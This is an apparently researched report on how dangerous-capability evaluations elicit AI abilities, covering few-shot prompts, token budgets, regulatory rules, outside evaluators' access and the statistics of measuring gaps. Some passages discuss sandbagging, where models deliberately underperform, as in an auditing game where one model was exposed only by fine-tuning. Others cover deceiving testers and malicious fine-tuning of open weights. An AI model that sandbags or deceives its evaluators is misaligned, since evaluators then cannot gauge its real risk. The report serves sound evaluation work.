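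Tasks that take people longer also require more tokens. AISI compared human completion times with the fewest tokens any agent needed, using 78 of its own exercises and 211 software tasks from METR. It gives rough figures of thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These figures do not fit well with the power law it describes, which has an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0. If token use rose with human time to that power, an hour-long task would need at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, rather than roughly 1,000 times. AISI may instead have fitted human time as a function of token use, but it had not yet published the full analysis.

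A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which a model has an 80% chance of success. For the best models on its cyber exercises, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The larger budget also made recent progress look about 60% faster, since newer models benefited more from it.

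Extra attempts account for part of these gains. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was correct, even if the model could not tell which one. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model learned whether its answers were right and 8.3 when it did not. Counting only the first or last answer lowered scores on most tests. The higher figures are more relevant to cyberattacks than to questions whose answers the user cannot check.

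A larger budget does not always improve scores. On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets improved scores on Cybench, a set of offensive security exercises, but made no meaningful difference on a test of investigating attacks. On that test, agents often used the extra budget for more searches after missing the key evidence.

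*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that regularly reached its token limit but scored hardly any better on Cybench with a much higher limit. Reaching the limit therefore doesn't by itself show that the limit was too low. Testers have to raise it and see whether the score changes.

AISI thinks extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. In an earlier post, AISI reported that larger budgets had rarely changed results in cyber tests until November 2025, but that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. METR's older study, in which scores had levelled off by 500,000 tokens, fits this pattern.

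### Written procedures and self-written notes

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much written procedures help agents. It tested 18 combinations of model and scaffold on 87 tasks in eight fields, with and without a folder of instructions that people had prepared. The instructions raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The average gain was 18.9 points on the seven cyber security tasks and 28.8 points on the 14 natural science tasks.

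The procedures covered types of problem, and the researchers rejected any procedure that gave away a task's solution. They also rejected tasks on which the procedures made no measurable difference, so the average benefit is probably higher than it would be for an ordinary set of tasks. They did not run a control with irrelevant text of the same length.

The procedures helped partly with format. On the ten tasks with the largest gains, they often specified details such as the file format the scoring program required, much as the examples in the maths test led Qwen2.5 to mark its answers with hash signs. Other procedures contained working scripts or specialist methods, which supply more of the capability itself.

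Compact and standard-length procedures raised scores by about 20 points, while comprehensive ones raised them by 0.7. Procedures lowered the score on 13 of the 87 tasks, often because they prescribed a more complicated method than the task needed.

The scaffold affected how well a model used the procedures. Without the procedures, Claude Opus 4.7 scored about the same in two scaffolds, at 43.0% and 42.1%. With them, it reached 61.2% in Anthropic's Claude Code but only 53.1% in OpenHands, an open-source alternative. Testing the model only without the procedures would have missed most of this difference.

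In the three combinations that Li and colleagues tested, agents that wrote their own procedures before starting scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than agents with no procedures. The agents sometimes failed to find the procedure files they had written, or followed mistakes they had stated confidently in them. Writing the files also took effort away from solving the task.

This is evidence against relying on an agent's untested advice to itself, but an optimiser that tests each revision on practice tasks might do better. Such methods are difficult to compare. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), which studies agents that improve their own skills, notes that it and two earlier papers used different versions of *SkillsBench*, so their gains are not directly comparable.

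A procedure also needs useful content. *mimeo* (2026) tested files that describe how particular experts approach engineering problems. In this small experiment, no difference in advice quality remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

In a misuse test, the criterion for solved examples also applies to procedures, except that the person in the threat scenario only has to be able to obtain them, not write them. Li and colleagues counted about 2 million publicly listed skills, many of which a novice could download.

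### Comparing the gains

| Change | Test | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Post-trained GPT-4 instead of the base model with a demonstration | METR's 195 tasks | About +25 |
| More tools and a model that picks actions | METR's 195 tasks | +8, not significant |
| New scaffold for GPT-4o | InterCode-CTF | +42, with fewer attempts |
| Ten attempts instead of one for GPT-4o | InterCode-CTF | +20 |
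| 10 million tokens instead of 1 million | FrontierMath | +12 |
| 30 million tokens instead of 16 million | SWE-Bench Pro | +0.3 |
| Procedures prepared by people | *SkillsBench* | +17 |
| Procedures written by the agent | *SkillsBench* | −8 to −12 |

Human-written procedures helped about as much as the more successful budget increases, and far more than model-written procedures. But these figures do not establish a general ranking, because the largest gain came from replacing a poor scaffold and the smallest from adding to an already large budget. A percentage point can also be much harder to gain on one test than on another.

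Davidson and colleagues address the last problem with a measure called the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training computation to get the same improvement without the technique. If a model trained with computation $C$ reaches a certain score with the technique, and a model of the same family would need computation $C'$ to reach that score without it, the gain is

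$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

On SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, the version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters did better with examples in the prompt than the version with 175 billion did without them. OpenAI trained both on the same amount of text, so training computation was proportional to size. Adding examples therefore helped the smaller model more than increasing its training computation by a factor of about 26 (175/6.7) would have. On two other tests, the same method gave a gain equivalent to only about doubling the training computation.

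When no pair of models matches so neatly, Davidson and colleagues sometimes assume that each tenfold increase in computation adds a fixed number of points, $s$. A technique that adds $g$ points then has a gain of $10^{g/s}$. METR's results allow a rough calculation of this kind. Moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 added about 25 points, and Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 took about ten times as much training computation as GPT-3.5. METR's 8-point improvement in scaffolding would then be worth

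$$10^{8/25} \approx 2.1,$$

or about twice the training computation. This is only an illustration, because the 8 points may be chance and the two models probably differ in more than computation.

The measure works less well for agents than for question tests. A model without tools cannot browse the web however much training it receives, so the measure gives no meaningful value for adding a browser. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one agent scaffold with another instead. The measure can also give very large values when extra training barely improves a score. One of their estimates for a maths test was 1.2 million, and they consider some of these figures implausibly high.

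Phuong and colleagues proposed a different measure, expert bits, which is the amount of information a human expert has to give an agent for the agent to succeed. Choosing one of $n$ equally likely options supplies $\log_2 n$ bits, so an expert who picks the best of eight proposed actions supplies 3 bits. If the agent needs this help at four points in a task, the total is 12 bits.

Counting the bits of expert help an agent needs distinguishes between agents that would all fail an ordinary test. An agent that needs 12 bits is much closer to success than one that needs 60. However, the count depends on the expert, who may not know the easiest route or may step in when the agent would have recovered by itself.

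Expert bits also indicate what better elicitation might achieve. Turtayev and colleagues note that Phuong and colleagues' agents often had the correct action among their options but did not rank it first. A model trained to pick actions, like METR's, could supply some of the missing bits without an expert, and so could repeated runs. An agent that chose at random among eight options at each of the four points would succeed about once in 4,096 runs, and some attackers may be able to afford that many.

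## What developers, evaluators and rules ask for

A rule that requires dangerous-capability tests means little unless it also covers elicitation, which can change a score by tens of percentage points. The main rules do cover it, and their standard is generally that developers should match the effort of a realistic attacker and may choose their own methods. The rules' central passages on elicitation do not mention solved examples in prompts.

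### The EU's Code of Practice

The most detailed requirements are in the safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025. Developers who sign it must evaluate their most advanced models with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Their techniques must minimise the risks of underestimating a model's capabilities and of the model deceiving its testers, for example by sandbagging. The Code suggests adjusting computation, rate limits, scaffolds and tools, and "conducting fine-tuning and prompt engineering", which presumably includes few-shot prompting.

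The Code also requires developers' elicitation to match, at a minimum, what the misusers in each risk scenario could carry out and how people are expected to use the model. A company that plans to sell a model inside a coding agent therefore cannot test it only with bare questions. The Code defines "state of the art" as going beyond best practice, so the standard should rise as elicitation methods improve.

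The Code suggests that developers show their results are sound by repeating tests under different conditions, including with prompts of different strength. It also suggests making results reproducible by giving the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, secure access to the elicitation techniques. A developer could therefore disclose its prompts to the regulator and leave them out of its public report.

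Elicitation can also affect whether a model needs independent testing. The Code normally requires developers to bring in independent evaluators, but they can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one whose risks have already been accepted. Among other things, they must show that the new model scores no higher on quick benchmark tests. Suppose the older model scored 60% with five examples in the prompt and the new one scores 58% with none. The new model would seem no more capable, even if five examples would raise its score to 70%. The Code applies its elicitation standard to these benchmarks too, but the exemption does not explicitly require the same prompt for both models.

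Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the "presumption of conformity" a strong incentive to sign, because regulators will assume that a developer who follows the Code complies with the EU's AI Act. Developers who do not sign must show in other ways that they comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). There has therefore been little time to see how strictly the Commission will interpret "state of the art".

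### The companies' own frameworks

The largest developers have similar standards. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI aims to approximate what the attacker in its threat model could get from a model. It calls for testing with the most capable settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the best available scaffolds, as well as fine-tuning if the company will release the weights.

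The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that applied in 2025 called for tests on models without safety training, and for testers to consider what a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for suitable scaffolds and other additions to the model. None of these passages mentions few-shot prompts, though expert prompting would normally include them.

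Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a company has kept such commitments. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The criteria cover much more than elicitation, and they assess companies' promises rather than their actions. But the researchers found that most companies use phrases such as "as appropriate" for important decisions, and that some revisions weakened earlier commitments without clear justification.

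The wording of a developer's framework can have legal consequences. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. If a framework requires fine-tuning only "where appropriate", a developer that skips it can argue that it did not violate the framework.

### Guidance for benchmark tests

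In January 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, published draft guidance titled *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST AI 800-2). The draft, which was open for comment until the end of March, describes preliminary, voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running tests and reporting results.

*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026) describes a draft under which evaluators should report margins of error and avoid claims beyond what a benchmark measures. The draft also treats whether to give a model internet access as an important choice, because the model might look up the answers.

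The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the United States and the EU, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026. The guide builds on the NIST draft and covers elicitation in more detail. Under the guide, evaluators should always mark answers the same way for every model, but they can vary the prompts and settings used to produce those answers if they want to find each model's best performance.

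Using the same prompt for every model can underestimate what some of them can do, even if it looks fair. In Pushkin and colleagues' maths tests, solved examples improved Llama-3.1's performance but worsened Mathstral's.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also warns evaluators against overfitting their elicitation to the test questions. It asks evaluators who refine a prompt to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Readers could then see whether the testers had tried examples and how much the examples helped. The network's guide mainly covers question tests and refers readers to other sources on designing agent tests.

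### What developers disclose

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compares the elicitation methods that eight developers reported for their models in *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The table shows the comparison's details for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. "Not listed" means that the comparison omits the detail, which may still appear in the developer's own report. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

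| Model and tests | Version tested | Examples in the prompt | Attempts | Budget and tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, CBRN | Helpful-only versions in some tests | Not listed | 5 on long virology questions | Extended reasoning, tools and agent scaffolds |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, cyber | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Flexible token limits, code editor and terminal |
| GPT-5, capture-the-flag and simulated networks | Helpful-only in some tests, which ones not specified | Not listed | 12 | Tools, token limit not listed |
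| GPT-5, AI research (SWE-bench and MLE-Bench) | Helpful-only in some tests, which ones not specified | Not listed | Several, number not listed | Not listed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, CBRN | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Open-ended conversations over several turns |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, cyber | Not listed | Not listed | 10 to 50 | Scaffold and tools |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AI research | Not listed | Not listed | 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 of 2 hours | About 32 hours in total either way |

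In its comparison, the institute does not state whether any of these tests was zero-shot or few-shot. It organised the comparison around the methods named in the Code, which do not include few-shot prompts, so the omission does not show that the developers used no examples. But readers cannot use the comparison to work out how much examples changed any score.

The cyber results are also hard to compare because developers allow different numbers of attempts, so equally capable models could get very different scores. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving an exercise on each independent attempt, and a developer counts the exercise as solved if any attempt succeeds. The model would solve it 46% of the time with 12 attempts and 92% of the time with 50.

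The Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 system card mentions helpful-only versions, scaffolds and prompting but does not specify which tests used them. The institute found no mention of elicitation for Meta's Llama 4, xAI's Grok-4, DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

Some reports from 2026 give individual details, such as the use of helpful-only model versions in Anthropic's influence and manipulation tests and the token limits in AISI's capture-the-flag exercises.

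### The dispute over basic elicitation

In 2024, critics who compared the evaluations published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind called their elicitation basic. They wanted developers to read transcripts for easily fixable failures, publish enough detail for others to check the tests, and show that their private scaffolds worked at least as well as public ones. Some also argued that dangerous-capability tests should include results with no examples, with several examples, with several attempts and after fine-tuning, as machine-learning researchers routinely report.

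In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as asking for a chain of thought or sampling several answers and choosing the best. It said it believed the remaining elicitation gap was small.

That belief is hard to assess without scores from before and after better elicitation. METR's 2024 study gives it some support, because scaffolding produced only a small gain, but the gain on InterCode-CTF was much larger. Anthropic may have been right about its own tests, but a small gain on one test is weak evidence that better elicitation would add little on others.

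Critics accepted that weak elicitation could be adequate if the developer left a large enough safety margin below its threshold. For example, a developer that expects better elicitation to add at most 15 points could begin preparing safeguards when a model's score on a simple test comes within 20 points of the threshold. This works only if the developer has a good estimate of the gain from better elicitation, and the critics warned that this gain can be large and unpredictable.

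Anthropic has since reported using the methods it had omitted, or close equivalents. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, the Future of Life Institute lists extended reasoning, five attempts on some virology questions, and prompts that testers revised after studying failures. Failing to ask for a chain of thought also matters less now that reasoning models write one unprompted. The complaint about disclosure is still largely justified, because developers rarely publish both a baseline score and the best score on the same hazardous-knowledge test.

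### Fine-tuning an open model for the worst case

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall them, and anyone who downloads them can train the model further on a harmful task. A test that uses only prompts therefore covers just part of the threat.

OpenAI tried this kind of training on its open-weight gpt-oss models before releasing them in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues (2025) call the method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. To measure biological risk, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. To measure cyberattack risk, they trained it as an agent on capture-the-flag exercises.

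Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss's results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its High threshold in both domains, and with those of open-weight models from other developers. Even after the harmful training, gpt-oss performed worse than o3. In biology, it may have been slightly more capable than existing open models, but it did not substantially advance their capabilities. OpenAI cited these results as part of its reason for releasing the models.

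This is much better evidence about what an attacker with the weights could do than a failed few-shot test would be. It is still only a lower bound, because it reflects what one team achieved with 2025 methods, and the weights remain available as training methods improve. Critics raised a similar concern about open models in 2024, when developers were just beginning to train models to reason at length. They argued that a test done before such training would underestimate the systems that others could later build from the same weights. The gpt-oss models already had training of this kind, which reduces that particular concern but not the general one about future training methods.

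The comparison with other open models has a different weakness. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry. If each new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every developer can truthfully report a marginal increase while the total risk keeps growing. The comparison with o3 avoids some of this problem because OpenAI had assessed o3 against a fixed threshold.

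Few developers of open models have published comparable work. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of elicitation for five models, three of which (Llama 4, R1 and GLM-4.6) have public weights.

### What access allows outside evaluators to do

A developer can use any elicitation method on its own model, but an outside evaluator can use only the methods its access permits. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access before release into three levels. The table matches these levels, and no early access, to methods from the experiments described earlier.

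| Access | Methods available |
|---|---|
| Released product only | Few-shot prompts, chains of thought and scaffolds, but with safeguards on and limits on the number of queries |
| Black-box: evaluators can send prompts and read outputs | The same methods before release, sometimes on a helpful-only version and with the reasoning visible |
| Grey-box: evaluators can also see some internal values | Scoring by the probability of each answer letter, as in the original WMDP test |
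| White-box: full access to the model's internals | Fine-tuning, soft prompts and changes to attention heads |

Few-shot prompting is available to every evaluator, while fine-tuning usually is not. This difference matters most when a model sandbags. In Taylor and colleagues' auditing game, the testers identified the model Cedar as a sandbagger only after fine-tuning it. An evaluator with black-box access can report that prompting revealed no dangerous capability, but it can't check a developer's claim that fine-tuning revealed none either.

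Charnock and colleagues point out that reading a model's chain of thought helps evaluators, to some extent, distinguish a refusal or deliberate underperformance from a real limit. Access to the probabilities of different answers can also make measurements less noisy, because evaluators don't have to estimate those probabilities from repeated samples.

Time also limits which methods evaluators can use. AISI and Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. AISI has estimated that quick automated tests take a few days, while tests with elicitation tailored to the model take one to two weeks. Less than a week therefore leaves little time to develop a good scaffold, let alone fine-tune the model. AISI also acknowledged in 2024 that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to elicit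 as much as a well-motivated attacker could.

The Code goes further, calling for adequate access that includes, as appropriate, a model's internal values and the version with the fewest safeguards. It gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations. Evaluators should also have enough computation to repeat long runs, and engineering support to find software faults or refusals that artificially lower scores. However, "as appropriate" leaves room for disagreement. Charnock and colleagues think black-box access could be enough for a minor update, while a model with a large jump in capability might need white-box access.

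Companies have reasons to limit evaluators' access to their models. Evaluators who can fine-tune a model may learn how to bypass its safeguards, and that information could leak. Even answer probabilities can reveal details of a model's design. An industry submission during the drafting of the Code objected that the proposed demands for time, computation and access went far beyond existing practice. The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that outside assessments can complement internal ones but not replace them, partly because internal teams know their systems better.

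Charnock and colleagues believe that companies can manage most of the security risk. For example, a developer could let evaluators fine-tune a model through a controlled interface without giving them a copy of the weights. This would raise the developer's staff costs, but it would let outsiders repeat the tests that claims about fine-tuning depend on.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) reports that by September 2026 key AI companies had committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, and discusses how to make the results useful. How well evaluators can elicit a model's capabilities depends largely on whether that access includes permission to train the model and enough time to do it well.

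## Designing an evaluation that measures the gap

To measure an elicitation gap, testers have to decide which scores to compare and how to obtain them. Three published protocols cover most of these decisions. METR (2024) wrote guidelines for eliciting agents' abilities. AISI's research teams use a shared checklist. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out six phases for evaluating any AI system, in which testers register a written plan before they collect data.

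Each protocol has a different purpose. METR wants to avoid missing abilities that a little more work would reveal. AISI wants experiments by different teams to be comparable and reproducible. Carro and colleagues want to prevent selective reporting, in which testers run several analyses and publish only the ones that suit them.

There is little evidence on how well any of these approaches works. METR called its advice "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet run a full evaluation using its own guidelines. Carro and colleagues demonstrate their approach on five existing studies and a hypothetical one.

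### The actor, the baseline and the conditions

The evaluator first decides whose resources the test should match. AISI distinguishes people by their skill at elicitation, knowledge of the subject and access to computing power. Suppose the concern is a biology graduate with a paid account for a hosted model, two weeks to spend and no training in machine learning. This person can write solved examples and choose the highest reasoning setting, but can't fine-tune the model. If the concern is a group that has stolen the weights, the test also needs a fine-tuning condition.

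Carro and colleagues separate a project's goal from its technical objective because many evaluators decide what to measure without saying why. Here, the goal is to decide whether the model needs safeguards. The technical objective is to estimate the model's biology score under the best elicitation the graduate could manage, and the gap between that score and the baseline.

The baseline should be a competent zero-shot prompt that states the answer format. A careless prompt inflates the gap, as happened when the marking program could not read most of Qwen2.5's maths answers. Testers should write the prompt before they see any results, and record the model version and settings with it.

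The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to also record who hosts the model, since two companies can serve the same model with different context lengths or numerical precision. Comparing a few answers with published results can reveal a degraded copy. As a broader check, METR suggests running the whole procedure on a reference model whose approximate score is known.

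For the biology test, the list of conditions might look like this.

| Condition | What it adds to the comparison |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot, with the answer format stated | The baseline |
| Five solved examples on a harmless subject | The effect of seeing the format and the type of question |
| Five solved examples on the tested subject | Any further effect of the subject matter |
| Highest reasoning setting, no examples | The effect of more reasoning alone |
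| Highest reasoning setting, with the better set of examples | Whether reasoning and examples help or hinder each other |
| Fine-tuning on development questions | What someone who can train the model could get, if the threat scenario includes such a person |

The evaluation tests the reasoning setting both with and without examples because examples can lower a reasoning model's score. The token limit should be high enough not to cut off responses in any condition, since a higher limit can raise a score by itself.

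Under Carro and colleagues' protocol, testers then register the plan in a time-stamped repository, which can be private. They may depart from the plan, but they must document and explain each change. Neither METR's guidelines nor AISI's published summary of its checklist includes pre-registration, although Carro and colleagues note that AISI has used it.

In medicine and psychology, pre-registration mainly restrains researchers who hope for a positive result. A developer testing for dangerous capabilities usually hopes for a low score, and can get one by trying less hard to elicit them. Its pre-registered plan should therefore commit it to a minimum effort, for example by listing the conditions it will run and the hours it will spend on prompts.

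### A six-point gain on 200 questions

Suppose the model answers 104 of 200 questions (52%) correctly with the baseline prompt and 116 (58%) with five examples. Comparing the answers question by question sorts the questions into four groups.

| | Right with examples | Wrong with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Right with zero-shot | 94 | 10 |
| Wrong with zero-shot | 22 | 74 |

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives two ways to calculate the uncertainty of such a difference. The first treats the two runs as independent samples. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary from sample to sample, is then

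$$\sqrt{\frac{0.52\times 0.48}{200}+\frac{0.58\times 0.42}{200}} \approx 0.050.$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The estimated gain is therefore 6 points plus or minus 9.7, which ranges from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 15.7, so we can't tell whether the true change is a gain or a loss.

Both runs used the same questions, however, so much of that uncertainty cancels out. A hard question lowers both scores and leaves the difference alone. The paired method gives each question +1 if the examples turned a wrong answer into a right one, −1 for the reverse, and 0 if nothing changed. Its standard error is

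$$\sqrt{\frac{32/200-0.06^2}{199}} \approx 0.028,$$

and the interval runs from 0.5 to 11.5 points. The extra precision costs nothing, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends paired comparison as a general practice.

The result is still borderline. McNemar's exact test, which *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) uses to compare two models, counts only the 32 answers that changed. If examples made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 10 would occur 5.01% of the time, just over the conventional 5% limit. If one of the 22 gained questions had been lost instead, the paired interval would have included zero.

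Related questions weaken the evidence further. Miller found that allowing for groups of questions about the same passage made the standard error three times as large on one reading test. Suppose the 200 biology questions come in groups of five, with each group about one research paper, and the changes within a group have a correlation of 0.2. The standard error then grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+4\times 0.2}\approx 1.34$, and the interval becomes −1.4 to 13.4.

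Testing more conditions has a similar effect. If the tester compares four conditions with the baseline and splits the permitted 5% error among those comparisons, the interval for the six-point gain is −1.0 to 13.0. One remedy is to name a single main comparison in the registered plan.

Another option is to analyse all the conditions together. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) does this for six models on 1,497 questions. In that test, claims about which model was better held up only when the analysis accounted for both the shared questions and the number of comparisons. NIST reports that a related method often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

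A larger test would help more than a better formula. The tester would need about 340 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of six points, assuming answers change at the same rate.

The decision about safeguards depends on the higher score, whether or not the gap is statistically significant. If the threshold is 60%, the model could be on either side of it, because the interval for the score of 58% runs from about 51% to 65%. In a protocol that accompanies its guidelines, METR (2024) recommends rerunning all the tasks until the whole interval is below the threshold, or else treating the model as above it. The tester has to correct for stopping early, because someone who checks after every run and stops the first time the interval is below the threshold will too often conclude wrongly that the model is below it.

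Repeated runs remove the randomness in the model's answers, but not the randomness from which questions are in the test. In an example from Miller, with difficulty spread evenly across the questions, unlimited repetition removes two-thirds of the variance. Here that would narrow the margin from 6.8 points to about 3.9, and the upper limit would still be 62%. Unless the threshold refers to performance on these exact questions, the tester needs new questions. Miller also advises against lowering the sampling temperature (which controls how random the model's answers are) just to make scores steadier, since that can change the score itself.

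### Picking the best of ten prompts

The paired interval is valid only if the tester chose both prompts in advance. Suppose the tester tries ten prompts on the 200 questions and reports the highest score. If the ten prompts are equally good and their scores have independent errors, with a standard error of 3.5 points (about right for a score near 58%), the highest score will on average be 5.4 points above the true one. The tester would then report a gain of about five points even though the choice of prompt made no difference.

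Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for it. Leaving out a term that is zero on fresh questions, the best of $K$ candidates looks better than it is by an average of

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, and $h^2$ is the share of their variance that reflects real differences. $\kappa_K$ is the expected number of standard deviations by which the best of $K$ random draws exceeds the mean, which is 1.54 for ten draws. If the prompts are equally good, $h^2$ is zero and the formula gives $3.5\times 1.54\approx 5.4$.

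If half the variance in scores comes from real differences between prompts, $\sigma$ rises to 4.95. The winning prompt's score then overstates its true performance by 3.8 points, but that true performance is still 3.8 points above the average prompt's. So trying many prompts is worthwhile, as long as the tester doesn't report the winning score as the result.

In practice the errors are correlated, because all ten prompts are scored on the same questions. An easy set raises every score without affecting which prompt scores highest. If any two prompts differed on about 32 questions, as in the example above, the bias would be about 3 points, which is still half of the six-point gain.

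The bias comes from sampling noise, not from models having seen the answers, so keeping the questions secret does not remove it. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) makes this point about leaderboards, and *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) makes a similar one about choosing prompts. The model's weights stay fixed throughout, so the separate test set is there to keep the choice of prompt from distorting the result.

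The tester chooses the prompt using development questions, freezes it, and then runs it and the baseline once on held-out questions. If the tester revises the prompt after seeing the held-out scores, those questions become development questions, and the final score must come from new held-out questions.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% of the set for tuning and 20–30% held out for the final score. It calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says absolute numbers matter more. With 200 questions, the held-out set would have about 50, and the paired interval would widen to about 11 points either way. A tester choosing among a handful of prompts would do better to reverse the proportions, because noise in the held-out set directly affects the reported gap, while noise in the tuning set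 can only lead to a slightly worse choice of prompt. Fine-tuning needs a larger tuning set because the model has to learn from it.

When questions are scarce, testers can also split them repeatedly. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, start with a fixed shortlist of prompts and a set of questions not used in tuning. They randomly split these questions in two, weight the prompts by their scores on one part, measure the weighted result on the other, and average over many such splits. In tests with eleven open models, correcting for selection in this way sometimes changed the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt beat the default.

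Their main setting weights prompts almost equally, so it needs adjusting for dangerous-capability evaluations. Two prompts that scored 58% and 52% would get weights of about 51.5% and 48.5%, and the result would be close to the average of the two scores. A tester who wants to know how well the model can perform with the best prompt should choose a setting that puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring one.

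### Choosing examples for hazardous questions

The examples must not overlap with the test, and searching for matching words will not catch every overlap. An example that explains why an enzyme stops working above a certain temperature could give away the answer to a differently worded question about a spoiled sample. A specialist who did not write the examples can read them alongside the held-out questions and mark any that help answer them. The tester should then replace the marked examples and keep the questions, since removing questions changes the test. The position and length of the correct option should also vary across the examples.

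Examples can cover a harmless subject. For a test about dangerous microbes, they could cover baker's yeast, with the same kind of question and the same number of reasoning steps. The tester can publish them, staff without clearance can write them, and they are less likely to supply hazardous facts or trigger a refusal. However, they may not bring out specialised knowledge as well as examples on the dangerous subject would. They are also a poor check for a model that sandbags selectively, like Oak in Taylor and colleagues' auditing game.

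The model's own solutions are a good source of examples. In Pushkin and colleagues' maths tests, they lowered Mathstral's performance far less than the dataset's solutions did. A tester can have the model answer development questions without examples and keep the solutions that an expert finds correct at every step. This selects questions the model can already answer, which are probably the easier ones, so expert-written solutions to hard questions are worth trying as well.

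Comparing harmless examples with examples on the tested subject helps separate the effects of format and content. With 200 questions, this control can detect only large effects. Reliably detecting a difference of 3 points would take about 1,400 questions if answers changed at the same rate as before. Similar results from the two sets on a small test therefore don't show that the hazardous content had no effect.

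### Failures and the final report

Once the scores are in, someone has to read the failures. METR divides them into three types:

- **Spurious failures** have an easy fix that would work on any task. Examples are refusals, instructions cut short by a software fault, and answers the agent submitted unchecked with most of its budget left.
- **Real failures** have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept.
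- **Tradeoffs** have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but one that checks less may make more mistakes.

Under METR's guidelines, testers correct spurious failures even on the final test, by rerunning the task, patching the error or counting the run as a success. They try to fix real failures on development tasks only, and leave any that remain. They may treat tradeoffs either way, as long as they decide before the final test.

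The tester has to apply this correction to both conditions. Suppose 14 of the 84 wrong answers with examples and 20 of the 96 wrong answers with the baseline prompt were refusals or unreadable. If the tester counts only the 14 as successes, the scores are 65% and 52%, and the gap grows to 13 points. If the tester counts both groups, the scores are 65% and 62%, and the gap is 3 points, so half of the original 6-point gain came from fewer refusals and formatting errors.

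Carro and colleagues' approach is stricter because any change after registration is a deviation that testers have to explain. The two approaches are compatible if the registered plan defines which failures are spurious and how to handle them. AISI's checklist includes a pilot study, which should expose many of these failures before the final test.

Testers also need to look for undeserved successes, such as when a model has memorised a solution. METR is less willing to discount these, because a developer could lower its score by calling successes spurious. It wants specific evidence, such as a long word-for-word quotation of a known solution, and does not accept a surprisingly high score alone. If exclusions and reruns significantly lower the total score, METR treats that as evidence that someone has gamed the test.

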